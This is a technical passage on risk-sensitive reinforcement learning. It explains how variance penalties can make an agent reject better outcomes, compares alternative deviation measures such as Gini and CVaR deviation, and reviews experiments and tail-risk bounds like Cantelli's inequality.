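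The value function stays quadratic in wealth, and the policy stays Gaussian, under some changes to the market. One example is a stock that switches between observable regimes, each with its own drift and volatility. The policy's mean and variance then differ between regimes.

If short-selling is banned, the best density is a normal distribution cut off at zero, because a full normal distribution always gives some probability to negative holdings. The effect of the cutoff depends on wealth, so the value function is no longer quadratic and the formulas for the mean and variance no longer hold. Trading costs and orders large enough to move prices cause similar problems. Large orders also make exploration necessary again, because the investor can no longer calculate what a different trade would have earned.

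In tasks outside finance, actions rarely affect the outcome linearly. With w fixed and an entropy reward, an agent should still choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−cost/τ), but the cost can have any shape, and the agent must track its accumulated reward to calculate the cost. For the delivery robot, this gives one probability for the road and one for the footbridge. A walking robot would need a neural network to approximate the cost, and neither Wang and Zhou's convergence theorem nor Huang and colleagues' regret bound covers that case.

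## When does a variance penalty reject a better outcome?

The continuous-time formulas rely on a quadratic objective, which has a peak. Past that peak, more money lowers the score, so a variance penalty can make an agent reject an option that could only have left it better off. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option that is never worse than another must not rank below it.

### A free ticket

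Suppose an agent can accept or decline a free ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The ticket's mean is 1 and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, so at β = 0.1 accepting it scores 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −8.9. Declining scores 0, so the agent declines, even though the ticket can't lose money.

In general, a prize x with probability p scores

px − βp(1 − p)x² = px[1 − β(1 − p)x],

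and the agent refuses it when β(1 − p)x exceeds 1. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.01, that rules out any prize above about 10.1. Making the prize even rarer hardly changes this limit, because 1 − p is already close to 1. If the prize is likely, the agent is more tolerant. At p = 0.9, it accepts prizes of up to 100.

While an agent is still learning, a variance penalty can also make occasional success score worse than constant failure. In the maze from *An Alternative to Variance*, with a goal reward of 20, success is worth about 110 more than failure. At β = 0.02, an agent that succeeds in fewer than 27% of its runs can raise its score by succeeding less often. It outscores an agent that always fails only if it succeeds in more than about 55% of its runs.

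### Where the fault begins

Take an outcome g with probability p and raise it by a small amount d. The mean rises by pd and the variance by 2p(g − E[G])d, so the score changes by

pd[1 − 2β(g − E[G])].

This is negative when g exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. The ticket's score therefore rises until the prize reaches about 5.05, then falls, and is negative for prizes above about 10.1. The agent in the two-step gambling example throws away its winnings for the same reason.

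A variance penalty cannot reject a better outcome if all possible returns lie within a range no wider than 1/(2β), because no outcome is then far enough above the mean for an improvement to lower the score. The delivery robot's returns lie between 0 and 20, so any β up to 0.025 is safe. Its preference for the footbridge at β = 0.02 is ordinary caution, since the road is sometimes worse. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the safe limit on β is 0.05 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.99.

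A wider range is not necessarily a problem if returns rarely pass the limit. In Panda and colleagues' wire study, the mean return was about 57 and the standard deviation was below 7. With β = 0.01, a penalty on Var(G) would start to penalize improvements only at 50 above the mean, which returns would almost never reach. With β = 1, the limit would be 0.5 above the mean, and close to half of the runs would pass it.

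With a per-step penalty, the same rule applies to single rewards, which is why a large reward at the goal can lower the score.

### The axioms of a sensible risk measure

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot can operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover its random cost Z. Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for the size of the deposit. Because Z is a cost, the mean-variance deposit is E[Z] + β Var(Z).

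| Axiom | What it requires | Mean-variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot whose costs are never higher than another's doesn't need a larger deposit | Fails |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost c raises the deposit by c | Holds |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Fails |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits combined | Fails |
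| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs rise and fall together, their deposits add up exactly | Fails |
| Law invariance | Costs with the same distribution need the same deposit | Holds |

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the first failure with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Across the four disturbances, the first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is therefore worse in one case and equal in the rest. At β = 1, the robot still picks the second controller, because it needs a deposit of only 3.4375, compared with 3.75 for the first.

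The paper lists only law invariance for mean-variance, but mean-variance also satisfies the paper's definition of translation invariance, because adding a constant c to the cost raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged.

Variance fails homogeneity and the two additivity axioms because it squares deviations. If two robots always incur the same cost Z, their combined cost has variance 4 Var(Z), while their separate variances add up to 2 Var(Z). These failures seem much less serious than the first. An agency might reasonably ask for more than twice the deposit if two robots always crash together. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the additivity axioms suit low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target can't do the two tasks separately, so it isn't clear what separate deposits would mean.

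Exponential utility fails the same three axioms in their comparison. Once translation invariance is corrected, it differs from mean-variance only on monotonicity. That difference greatly changes the value of the free ticket. With k = 0.2, exponential utility is close to E[G] − 0.1 Var(G) for small risks, but it gives the ticket a value of +0.05, compared with −8.9 under the variance penalty.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend measures that satisfy all six axioms, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues also object to mean-variance in *Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty* (2021). They give its lack of monotonicity as an example of how a measure can misrepresent risk, and they use CVaR to keep a simulated robot away from obstacles.

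### When mean and variance are enough

Defenders of mean-variance often appeal to expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. In this theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome and maximizes the average utility. If the utility is quadratic, u(G) = G − bG², its average is

E[G] − b(Var(G) + E[G]²),

which depends only on the mean and variance. But this utility falls once G exceeds 1/(2b). Quadratic utility therefore has the same fault as the variance penalty and can't excuse it.

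A variance penalty is easier to defend when returns are normally distributed. If G is normal, expected exponential utility ranks returns by exactly E[G] − (k/2) Var(G), so a mean-variance agent with β = k/2 makes the same choices as an agent maximizing that utility. Because exponential utility always rises with the return, the agent can't prefer one normal return to another normal return that is never worse. Raising only the highest outcomes would still lower its score, but the return would then no longer be normal.

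A variance penalty can reject a better outcome even when the mean and variance describe the whole distribution. In an example from *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), one cost is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the other is always 1.2. A mean and a variance fully describe any uniform distribution. At β = 4, the first cost scores 4/3 and the second 1.2, so the agent chooses a certain cost of 1.2 over one that never exceeds 1. To avoid this, a fixed penalty per unit of variance must also be the right trade-off for that family of distributions, as it is for normal returns and exponential utility.

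How well this defense works for a learning agent depends on the task. The return is usually close to normal, at least near its mean, when it is the sum of many small, nearly independent rewards, but not when the task ends in either success or failure.

Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz argued in 1979 that exact agreement isn't necessary, because a function of mean and variance can approximate expected utility closely over the range of returns that investors usually face. Logarithmic utility is a good example. If wealth grows by a fraction r, the utility gain is log(1 + r), and a quadratic approximation is r − r²/2:

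| Change in wealth | log(1 + r) | r − r²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 |
| +30% | 0.262 | 0.255 |
| +100% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| +300% | 1.386 | −1.5 |

The approximation is good for moderate gains and losses, but it peaks when wealth doubles and then gets the direction wrong.

For someone with wealth W and logarithmic utility, the approximation corresponds to β = 1/(2W). A β of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a wealth of 5, and the ticket's prize is 20 times that. A prize that large is far outside the range where the approximation works, and with true logarithmic utility this person would accept the ticket. With a wealth of 1,000, β would be 0.0005 and the ticket would score 0.95, almost its full mean. Levy and Markowitz's argument is therefore a good defense of mean-variance for risks that are small compared with wealth, but it doesn't cover rare windfalls.

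In some tasks, such as making identical parts, overshooting is a fault. Wang and Chapman suggest that penalizing variance may suit a self-driving car that must stay close to a planned path. They reject the penalty for flood levels, because unusually low water does less harm than unusually high water. A designer can test whether overshooting is a fault in a given task by asking whether an unusually good run should have gone a little worse. If so, a higher return isn't always a better outcome, and monotonicity in the return is the wrong requirement.

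### A monotone version

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, repair the criterion by changing it only where it fails. Their version gives the same score as ordinary mean-variance if no outcome is more than 1/(2β) above the mean. Otherwise, it first caps the return at a level κ, chosen so that

κ − E[min(G, κ)] = 1/(2β),

and then applies the ordinary formula to the capped return. The cap affects only the score, and the agent keeps the whole return. The new score is also the best ordinary score the agent could get if it could throw reward away, so the agent no longer gains by actually doing so.

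In a 2004 draft, Maccheroni and colleagues define the new score through an imaginary opponent who changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the average worse. If p is an outcome's true probability and q its new one, the score is

min over q of E_q[G] + (1/(4β)) × (E[(q/p)²] − 1).

The second term penalizes the opponent for choosing probabilities q that differ from the true probabilities p. If q could be negative, the minimum would be E[G] − β Var(G), with q/p = 1 − 2β(G − E[G]). This ratio is negative when a return is more than 1/(2β) above the mean. In effect, ordinary mean-variance gives the ticket's prize a probability of −0.188, so a larger prize lowers the score. The monotone version requires q to be at least zero.

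For a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, at β = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the scores are:

| Prize | Mean-variance | Monotone mean-variance | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| 100 | −8.9 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | −980 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The agent now accepts every ticket, but it ignores any prize money above about 5.05 and prefers a guaranteed 0.03 to a 1% chance of a million. Monotonicity prevents a better option from ranking lower, but it allows ties, which a small extra weight on the mean would break. Exponential utility always ranks a larger prize higher, though here the difference quickly becomes tiny as the prize grows.

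The 2004 draft also shows how the fault affects an investor. A safe asset pays no interest, and a risky asset has five possible returns, from a loss of 3% to a gain of 5%. The best return has a probability of 0.1. The investor can borrow, and β is 5. Maccheroni and colleagues then raise the best return and leave everything else unchanged:

| Best return | Share of wealth in the asset, mean-variance | Share of wealth in the asset, monotone version |
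|---|---|---|
| 5% | 208% | 208% |
| 10% | 136% | 184% |
| 20% | 67% | 184% |
| 50% | 25% | 184% |
| 200% | 6% | 184% |

In the last row, the asset has one chance in ten of tripling and never loses more than 3%, yet the mean-variance investor puts only 6% of their wealth into it. The monotone investor also buys a little less when the best return first rises, giving up some of the larger gain for smaller losses in the bad cases, but further increases don't change how much they buy.

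Switching to the monotone criterion sometimes leaves the best policy unchanged. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* proves that the ordinary and monotone criteria have the same optimal strategies in a continuous-time market where an untradable factor affects prices. Wang and Zhou's simpler one-stock market suggests why. For an investor who maximizes E[X_T] − β Var(X_T), wealth never reaches a level w that is 1/(2β) above mean final wealth, so no outcome passes the limit beyond which raising it would lower the objective.

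With discrete trading or price jumps, a large gain can push wealth above w. The investor could then improve the mean-variance score of the remaining wealth by taking out the surplus. *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which setting money aside makes the rest more efficient.

### Monotone mean-variance in reinforcement learning

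Reinforcement learning researchers already use the monotone version, though apparently not under that name. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study a family of criteria with the form

max over y of y + E[u(X − y)],

where X is a random payoff and u is a utility function. With u(t) = t − βt², this gives ordinary mean-variance. Xu and colleagues require u never to fall, so they use the quadratic only up to its peak at t = 1/(2β) and keep u constant after that. They call the result mean-variance and write it as E[X] − β Var(X), but that formula is correct only if no outcome is more than 1/(2β) above the mean. In all other cases, their criterion is the monotone version. *On the computation of optimal monotone mean-variance portfolios* (2012) had already connected this flattened quadratic to Maccheroni and colleagues'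 portfolios.

Xu and colleagues apply the criterion at each step to the value of the next state, so dynamic programming works. The transition probabilities are unknown, so their agent estimates them by counting observed transitions and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to the size of u(−n), where n is the number of steps left. For β = 0.1 and n = 10, that size is 20, compared with 10 for an agent that ignores risk, so the cautious agent explores more. Xu and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall grows with the number of runs and actions at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

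But this agent doesn't optimize the monotone score of the total return. Like the equilibrium agent, it would take the second reward in the two-step example whatever happened in the gamble.

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same family to the total return. As in Xia and Yu's method, fixing y gives an ordinary problem on the augmented state, but here the only reward is u(G − y), given at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that, for some choice of y, the best policy for this problem is also optimal for the original criterion. They cite mean-variance as the case where u is quadratic. The full quadratic falls after its peak, so it can still reject a better outcome. Keeping u constant beyond the peak would remove this fault.

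The same change would work in Xie and colleagues' policy-gradient method, which learns an auxiliary target y along with the policy. The agent would replace G with min(G, y + 1/(2β)) in both updates, and y would track the mean of the capped return. In the maze at β = 0.02, succeeding more often would raise the score at every success rate, so the objective would no longer push an agent early in training towards failing every time. Learning could still be slow, because successes would remain rare and the cap would reduce the return counted for each one.

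## Do other measures of spread avoid these faults?

Capping the return is one way to stop a variance penalty from rejecting better outcomes. Another is to replace variance with a different measure of spread, D(G), and maximize E[G] − βD(G). *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures, including variance.

### Nine ways to measure spread

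All nine are deviation measures, which means that they are zero for a constant return and stay the same if every return rises by the same amount. Write m for the mean return and G* for the return of a second, independent run. The eight alternatives to variance are:

- standard deviation, √Var(G);
- semivariance, E[max(0, m − G)²], which counts only returns below the mean;
- semideviation, the square root of the semivariance;
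- mean deviation, E|G − m|;
- mean-median deviation, the average distance from the median;
- Gini deviation, ½E|G − G*|, half the average distance between two runs;
- inter-quantile range, the gap between a high quantile and a low one, such as the 90% and 10% quantiles;
- CVaR deviation, m minus the average of a chosen worst fraction of returns.

Variance equals ½E[(G − G*)²], so Gini deviation differs from it only in not squaring the distance.

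Suppose one task usually returns 9 but returns 29 in 5% of runs. A second task is its mirror image, usually returning 11 but returning −9 in 5% of runs. Both have a mean of 10.

| Measure | Usually 9, sometimes 29 | Usually 11, sometimes −9 | Effect of multiplying rewards by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 19 | 19 | × 100 |
| Semivariance | 0.95 | 18.05 | × 100 |
| Standard deviation | 4.36 | 4.36 | × 10 |
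| Semideviation | 0.97 | 4.25 | × 10 |
| Mean deviation | 1.9 | 1.9 | × 10 |
| Mean-median deviation | 1 | 1 | × 10 |
| Gini deviation | 0.95 | 0.95 | × 10 |
| Inter-quantile range (10% to 90%) | 0 | 0 | × 10 |
| CVaR deviation (worst 20%) | 1 | 4 | × 10 |

Seven of the measures grow in proportion to the rewards, so a designer can switch from dollars to dimes without changing β. Only semivariance, semideviation and CVaR deviation penalize the windfall less than the disaster. The inter-quantile range does not reflect either, because 5% of runs fall outside the quantiles it compares.

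The inter-quantile range also isn't subadditive, meaning the spread of a sum can exceed the sum of the spreads. A ticket with an 8% chance of a prize has a range of zero, but two independent tickets win at least one prize 15% of the time, so their combined range is the size of the prize. Furman, Wang and Zitikis (2017) call a deviation measure coherent if it is subadditive and scales with the return. Variance and semivariance fail the second condition. Luo and colleagues say CVaR deviation is coherent for the upper tail but not the lower. This seems to be a mistake, since the lower-tail deviation of G is the upper-tail deviation of −G.

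Wang and Chapman describe a semideviation without squares. For a return G with mean m, it is the average shortfall below the mean, E[max(0, m − G)]. Shortfalls and excesses around a mean always balance, so this semideviation is half the mean deviation, and it equals 0.95 for both tasks in the example. Leaving out returns above the mean is therefore not enough to separate windfalls from disasters. The semideviation in the table separates them because it squares the shortfalls before averaging, which gives a few large ones more influence.

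### Monotonicity now depends on β

Even a measure that counts only low returns can increase when a windfall gets larger, because the windfall raises the mean. If the 29 in the first task becomes 49, the mean rises from 10 to 11, and the usual return of 9 is 2 below the mean instead of 1. The semivariance rises from 0.95 to 3.8 and the CVaR deviation from 1 to 2. Whether the score rises or falls depends on β.

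For Gini deviation, the condition is easy to see from the quantiles. Let q(α) be the return that a fraction α of runs don't exceed. Then E[G] = ∫q(α)dα and the Gini deviation is ∫q(α)(2α − 1)dα, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The score is therefore

∫ q(α)[1 − β(2α − 1)] dα.

The worst return has a weight of 1 + β and the best a weight of 1 − β. If β is at most 1, no weight is negative, so improving an outcome can't lower the score. At β = 1.2, the weights are negative for α above 0.917, so improving the best 8.3% of runs lowers the score. At β = 1, the score is the expected return of the worse of two independent runs.

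An agent with β ≤ 1 therefore accepts the free ticket from the previous section, however large the prize. An agent with β = 1.2 refuses the ticket whatever the size of the prize. Under a variance penalty, the safe range of β shrinks as the returns spread out, but the limit for Gini deviation is always 1.

Semideviation has the same limit. Take an outcome above the mean, with probability p, and raise it by a small amount d. The mean rises by pd, every shortfall grows by pd, and the score changes by

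pd[1 − βS/s],

where S is the average shortfall and s is the semideviation. An average can't exceed the root mean square of the same numbers, so S/s is at most 1 and any β up to 1 is safe. (Raising an outcome below the mean is safer still, because it also reduces a shortfall.) No higher limit works for every return, because S/s approaches 1 as the prize becomes rarer. It is 0.995 for the free ticket, so an agent refuses the ticket once β exceeds about 1.005.

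With semivariance, the change in score is pd(1 − 2βS), which is negative when the average shortfall S exceeds 1/(2β). S is at most a quarter of the range of returns, so any β up to 2 divided by the range is safe. This is four times the limit for variance. At β = 0.1, the ticket that pays 100 scores 0.90 and the agent accepts it, but the agent refuses the ticket if the prize is above about 1,010.

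Standard deviation fails at every positive β. The score falls when an outcome more than 1/β standard deviations above the mean improves, and a prize that is rare enough is always that far above the mean. The free ticket's prize is almost ten standard deviations above the mean, so the agent refuses the ticket at any β above about 0.1. The inter-quantile range also fails at every positive β, because raising a few returns near the upper quantile can widen the range while hardly changing the mean.

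The remaining limits on β are 1 for mean-median deviation, 1/2 for mean deviation and 1 for CVaR deviation. With CVaR deviation, the score is (1 − β)E[G] + β CVaR. When β is at most 1, this is a weighted average of the mean return and the average of the worst cases.

### The Gini policy gradient

*An Alternative to Variance*, the 2023 paper that introduced Gini deviation to reinforcement learning, treats the definition ½E|G − G*| as hard to differentiate and starts from the quantile form instead. With ψ for ∇log P(run), F(t) for the probability that the return is at most t, and b for an upper bound on the return, *An Alternative to Variance* obtains

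∇GD(G) = −E[ψ ∫ (2F(t) − 1) dt], integrating from G to b.

To estimate this, the agent runs the policy n times, sorts the returns, approximates F by a staircase and gives each run's ψ the resulting weight. The staircase introduces some bias. In 2025, Luo and colleagues replaced it with an unbiased estimate in which the weight on run i is

(2/(n − 1)) × (sum of max(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over the other runs j) − (b + Rᵢ).

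Both formulas hide a simpler one. Writing the maximum of two numbers as half of their sum plus half of their distance, and dropping terms that average to zero, gives

∇GD(G) = E[|G − G*| ψ].

The same result follows from the original definition, because each of the two runs contributes half of the gradient. The agent can weight every run by its average distance from the other runs in the batch. It doesn't need a second batch, since different runs are already independent. It also doesn't need b. Luo and colleagues set b to the largest return in the batch, which brings back a small bias.

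Suppose the delivery robot takes the road half of the time. The return of a road trip that yields 0 differs from that of another run by 9.5 on average. The average difference is 10.5 for a road trip that yields 20, and only 5 for a footbridge trip. Reducing the spread therefore makes the road less likely. With the robot's single parameter, the gradient of the Gini deviation is 1.25 and the gradient of the mean is 0.25, so the robot becomes more likely to take the footbridge if β is above 0.2. Multiplying all rewards by 10 wouldn't change this threshold.

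The variance gradient has a similar form, with squared distance from the mean as the weight. Its estimate isn't necessarily noisier relative to the true gradient. For the robot, both estimates have a standard deviation of 14% of the true gradient if the agent knows the average distances exactly and subtracts the average weight. The squaring matters when returns become more similar during training. If two typical runs are 110 apart at first and 5 apart later, the Gini weights shrink by a factor of 22 and the variance weights by a factor of 484. A step size small enough for the early variance updates is then far too small for the later ones.

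### Glasser's inequality

Both papers by Luo's team cite Glasser's inequality to support the choice of Gini deviation, and both print it as Var(G) ≥ √3 GD(G). This is wrong, because multiplying the return by a small positive number c multiplies the left side by c² and the right side by c, so the inequality fails when c is small enough. For example, a return spread uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083 and a Gini deviation of 0.167, which makes the right side 0.289. The correct version has the standard deviation on the left, and its two sides are equal for the uniform distribution.

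Even the correct inequality gives a designer little protection, because it bounds the Gini deviation from above by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation can be large when the Gini deviation is small. The free ticket has a Gini deviation of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 9.95. A known range B for the returns gives a more useful bound. The squared difference between two runs' returns is then at most B times the absolute difference, so Var(G) ≤ B × GD(G). For the ticket, both sides equal 99.

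### Tests against variance-based methods

*An Alternative to Variance* compares a Gini agent with four earlier approaches: double sampling, the two-timescale method of Tamar and colleagues, the auxiliary-target method of Xie and colleagues, and the mean-variance policy iteration of Zhang and colleagues. In the maze, the risky cell gives a reward of −15 or 13 with probability 0.4 each, and −1 otherwise. In the moon landing, landing on the right half adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 90, so a cautious agent should land on the left.

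| Method | Maze, goal reward 20 | Maze, goal reward 40 | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini deviation | Learns the safe path | Learns the safe path | Lands, more often on the left |
| Double sampling | Performs well | Fails to reach the goal | No reasonable policy |
| Tamar and colleagues | Fails to reach the goal | Fails to reach the goal | No reasonable policy |
| Xie and colleagues | Takes the safe path much less often than the Gini agent | Does worse still | Learns to land, then stops landing |
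| Zhang and colleagues | Finds the safe path | Fails | Doesn't land |

In the landing task, the Gini agent's return was comparable to that of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that ignores risk. The per-step method of Zhang and colleagues failed in the second maze because of how it changes rewards. At β = 0.2, it turns a goal reward of 20 into about −61 early in training. Reaching the goal by the safe path then returns about −70, which is still better than the −95 from wandering until time runs out. It turns a goal reward of 40 into about −282, so the agent gets a higher return by avoiding the goal.

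Three further tasks used robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo: a balancing pole, a two-legged runner and a swimmer. The team added noise to the reward in one part of each track. The Gini agent earned more and spent less time in the noisy part than the agents that penalized total-return variance. Mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid the noise in all three tasks. The team then changed two of the tasks so that the noise faded as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini agent clearly tended to move forward.

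The results for variance partly reflect the objective itself. As explained earlier, a variance penalty with β above 1/110, or about 0.009, makes occasional success in the first maze score worse than constant failure. The risky cell has a variance of 156.8, and the detour adds at least two steps, because the lengths of two routes between the same cells of a grid always differ by an even number. The safe path therefore scores higher than the short one only if β is above 2/156.8, or about 0.013. Any β large enough to favor the safe path also pushes an agent that rarely succeeds towards failing every time.

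With double sampling at its chosen β of 1, this push continues until the agent succeeds in almost half of its runs. With Gini deviation at its chosen β of 1.2, the push ends when the agent succeeds in about 8% of its runs, whatever the goal reward. Double sampling evidently got past the difficult stage when the goal reward was 20, perhaps because random wandering reached the goal often enough.

The moon landing is a less fair comparison. The search for β started at 0.2 for two of the variance-based policy-gradient methods and at 0.4 for double sampling. If good and bad runs differ by 300, a β of 0.003 would avoid pushing the agent towards failure. It would still subtract 24 from the score of an agent that always lands on the right, which is enough to favor the left. The test therefore shows that a variance penalty is hard to tune with the usual list of weights, but a much smaller weight might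 have worked.

All the added noise in these tests is symmetric, so good surprises are as common as bad ones of the same size. The tests are evidence that a Gini agent learns more steadily, but they don't show whether it handles windfalls better. In the two-task example above, it treats a windfall exactly like a disaster.

### Nine measures in the same tasks

The 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues covers a wider range of noise. In the maze, the risky cell's reward follows a normal distribution, a uniform distribution, a mixture with rare outliers on both sides, or a Pareto distribution whose long tail is on the loss side, so the cell often gives a small reward and occasionally a large loss. The noise in the landing and robot tasks is normally distributed. This study therefore doesn't test rare large gains without equally rare large losses either.

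Agents that penalized variance or semivariance failed to learn reliably in all four mazes, while those that penalized any of the other seven measures learned the safe path. CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semideviation gave the steadiest learning, with CVaR deviation slightly faster. Standard deviation did worse with Pareto and uniform noise. Learning with the inter-quantile range was slow with the outliers, which lay outside the quantiles it compares. Mean-median deviation also had trouble with the outliers, because its gradient estimate counts a run at the median twice and the two contributions cancel.

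With the Pareto noise, the estimated variance gradient has infinite variance, no matter how many runs are used. The estimate relies on squared distances, which have finite variance only if the return has a finite fourth moment, E[G⁴], and this Pareto distribution doesn't have one. The estimated Gini gradient needs only a finite second moment to have finite variance.

In the landing task, agents trained with the same four measures landed on the left more than 80% of the time. The rate stayed below 60% with standard deviation and mean-median deviation. The four also did well on the balancing pole, though the Gini agent learned caution a little more slowly. On the two-legged runner, all measures except variance and semivariance gave higher returns than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method without a risk penalty. Agents trained with the inter-quantile range avoided the noisy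 area best, followed by those trained with Gini and CVaR deviation. Luo and colleagues conclude that CVaR and Gini deviation are the most consistent overall.

The weights they chose for the mazes often exceed the limits for monotonicity:

| Measure | Safe values of β | β in the four mazes |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR deviation | Up to 1 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mean-median deviation | Up to 1 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Gini deviation | Up to 1 | 1.0–1.4 |
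| Semideviation | Up to 1 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Mean deviation | Up to 0.5 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Standard deviation | None | 0.7–1.0 |
| Inter-quantile range | None | 0.3 |
| Semivariance | Depends on the average shortfall | 0.1 |
| Variance | Depends on the range of returns | 0.1 |

Of the four steadiest measures, only CVaR deviation stayed within its limit in every maze. With the Gini weights used in three of the mazes, an agent would refuse a free ticket. This did no visible harm because the mazes contain no such tickets, but the same weights could give a different result in a task with rare windfalls.

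The last two rows also suggest that the comparison understates how well variance and semivariance can perform. The weights for every measure were chosen from the same range, 0.1 to 1.5, although these two are in squared units. Both were given the smallest weight, 0.1, in all four mazes. With normal noise of standard deviation 20, a variance penalty at β = 0.1 subtracts 40 for crossing the risky cell. Smaller weights might have made learning steadier, though they would still have to be large enough to justify the detour.

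### Mean-semivariance with average rewards

In another 2022 paper, Ma and colleagues also used semivariance as a per-step penalty, for processes that run forever and in which the agent maximizes its average reward. Luo and colleagues distinguish this setting from their own, which concerns the total return of a run.

A per-step semivariance penalty can avoid one fault of per-step variance. In the earlier example, where a run has nine rewards of −1 and then a goal reward, a variance penalty at β = 0.1 gave a higher score for missing a goal worth 20 than for reaching it. With semivariance, raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 raises the score from −0.01 to 0.70, while missing the goal still scores −1. However, the run is still penalized even though nothing in it is random.

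Semivariance is harder to optimize than variance in one respect. With variance, an agent can hold the mean fixed while it computes the gradient. With semivariance, it also has to account for the shortfalls that grow when the mean rises. If m is the average reward and S the average shortfall of a single reward below m, the gradient is the one for an ordinary agent with reward

(1 − 2βS)r − β max(0, m − r)²,

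where m and S stay fixed during the update. When S is above 1/(2β), the first coefficient is negative and the agent avoids rewards above the mean. This is the monotonicity condition for semivariance again, applied to single rewards.

### Evidence from other groups

The 2023 and 2025 experiments come from largely the same team, so their ranking of the measures needs independent confirmation. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) comes from a separate team and lists Gini deviation among existing risk criteria, but its method optimizes exponential utility, under which a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever the weight.

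Its difficulty is that an agent learning the average of e^(−kG) directly has to store numbers that can become too large or too small for a computer to handle. Granados and Pacheco have the agent learn the logarithm instead, and they rescale and clip the updates. They tested four settings of the risk parameter, two cautious and two risk-seeking, on a simple pole-balancing task. The direct approach learned an optimal policy with one setting, and the new version did so with all four.

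## Does low variance protect against catastrophe?

Penalizing variance protects only weakly against catastrophe, because a rare ruinous loss can add the same amount to variance as frequent small ones. Designers often use the penalty for safety, assuming that an agent with steady returns rarely causes a disaster.

### Three gambles with the same score

Suppose an agent can choose among three gambles, each with a mean return of 10 and a variance of 100:

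| Gamble | Usual return | Once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 or 20, equally likely | – |
| Disaster gamble | About 10.1 | About −990 |
| Windfall gamble | About 9.9 | About 1,010 |

Each gamble scores 10 − 100β, so a mean-variance agent has no preference among them. A variance limit allows all three or none. If the coin flip paid −1 or 21 instead, its variance would be 121, and the agent would prefer the disaster gamble to the coin flip at every positive β.

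The tie arises because an outcome that differs from the usual return by L and has a small probability p adds about pL² to the variance. A loss of 1,000 in one run out of 10,000 adds about 100, and so does a loss of 100 in one run out of 100.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that variance doesn't account for fat tails and can understate the risk from unlikely but severe events. They also cite Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) for the point that a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk. The true variance does include rare disasters, though. In the disaster gamble, the one bad run in 10,000 contributes 99.99 of the variance of 100. But a windfall or ordinary fluctuation could also produce a variance of 100, so variance alone can't distinguish them from a disaster.

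### What a variance limit guarantees

Variance does limit how likely a disaster can be. Write σ for the standard deviation of the return. Cantelli's inequality states that the return falls kσ or more below its mean with a probability of at most

1/(1 + k²).

To see why, let D = E[G] − G be the shortfall, which has mean zero. For any positive number u, a shortfall of at least kσ makes (D + u)² at least (kσ + u)². The mean of (D + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability of such a shortfall is at most (σ² + u²)/(kσ + u)². This bound is smallest at u = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

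The disaster gamble meets the bound exactly. Its loss lies √9,999 standard deviations below the mean, and 1/(1 + 9,999) is one in 10,000. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can therefore be tighter. It is far weaker than what a normal distribution would suggest:

| Standard deviations below the mean | Cantelli's bound | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 741 |
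| 5 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10 | 1 in 101 | About 1 in 10²³ |

A designer can use the inequality to set a variance limit, but the limit has to be very strict. The inequality guarantees that a return 1,000 or more below the mean occurs at most once in a million runs only if the variance is no more than about 1, which is the variance of a harmless coin flip between returns of 9 and 11.

The best mean-variance plan can have a long tail of losses. In the earlier continuous-time example, where the investor starts with 1 and aims for 1.4, final wealth has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Yet the investor has about a 0.18% chance of ending the year in debt, an outcome at least 8.6 standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance would be less than one in 10¹⁷. The plan raises the stake after losses, which usually wins the money back but occasionally makes the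 losses much larger.

### Disasters that never appear in training

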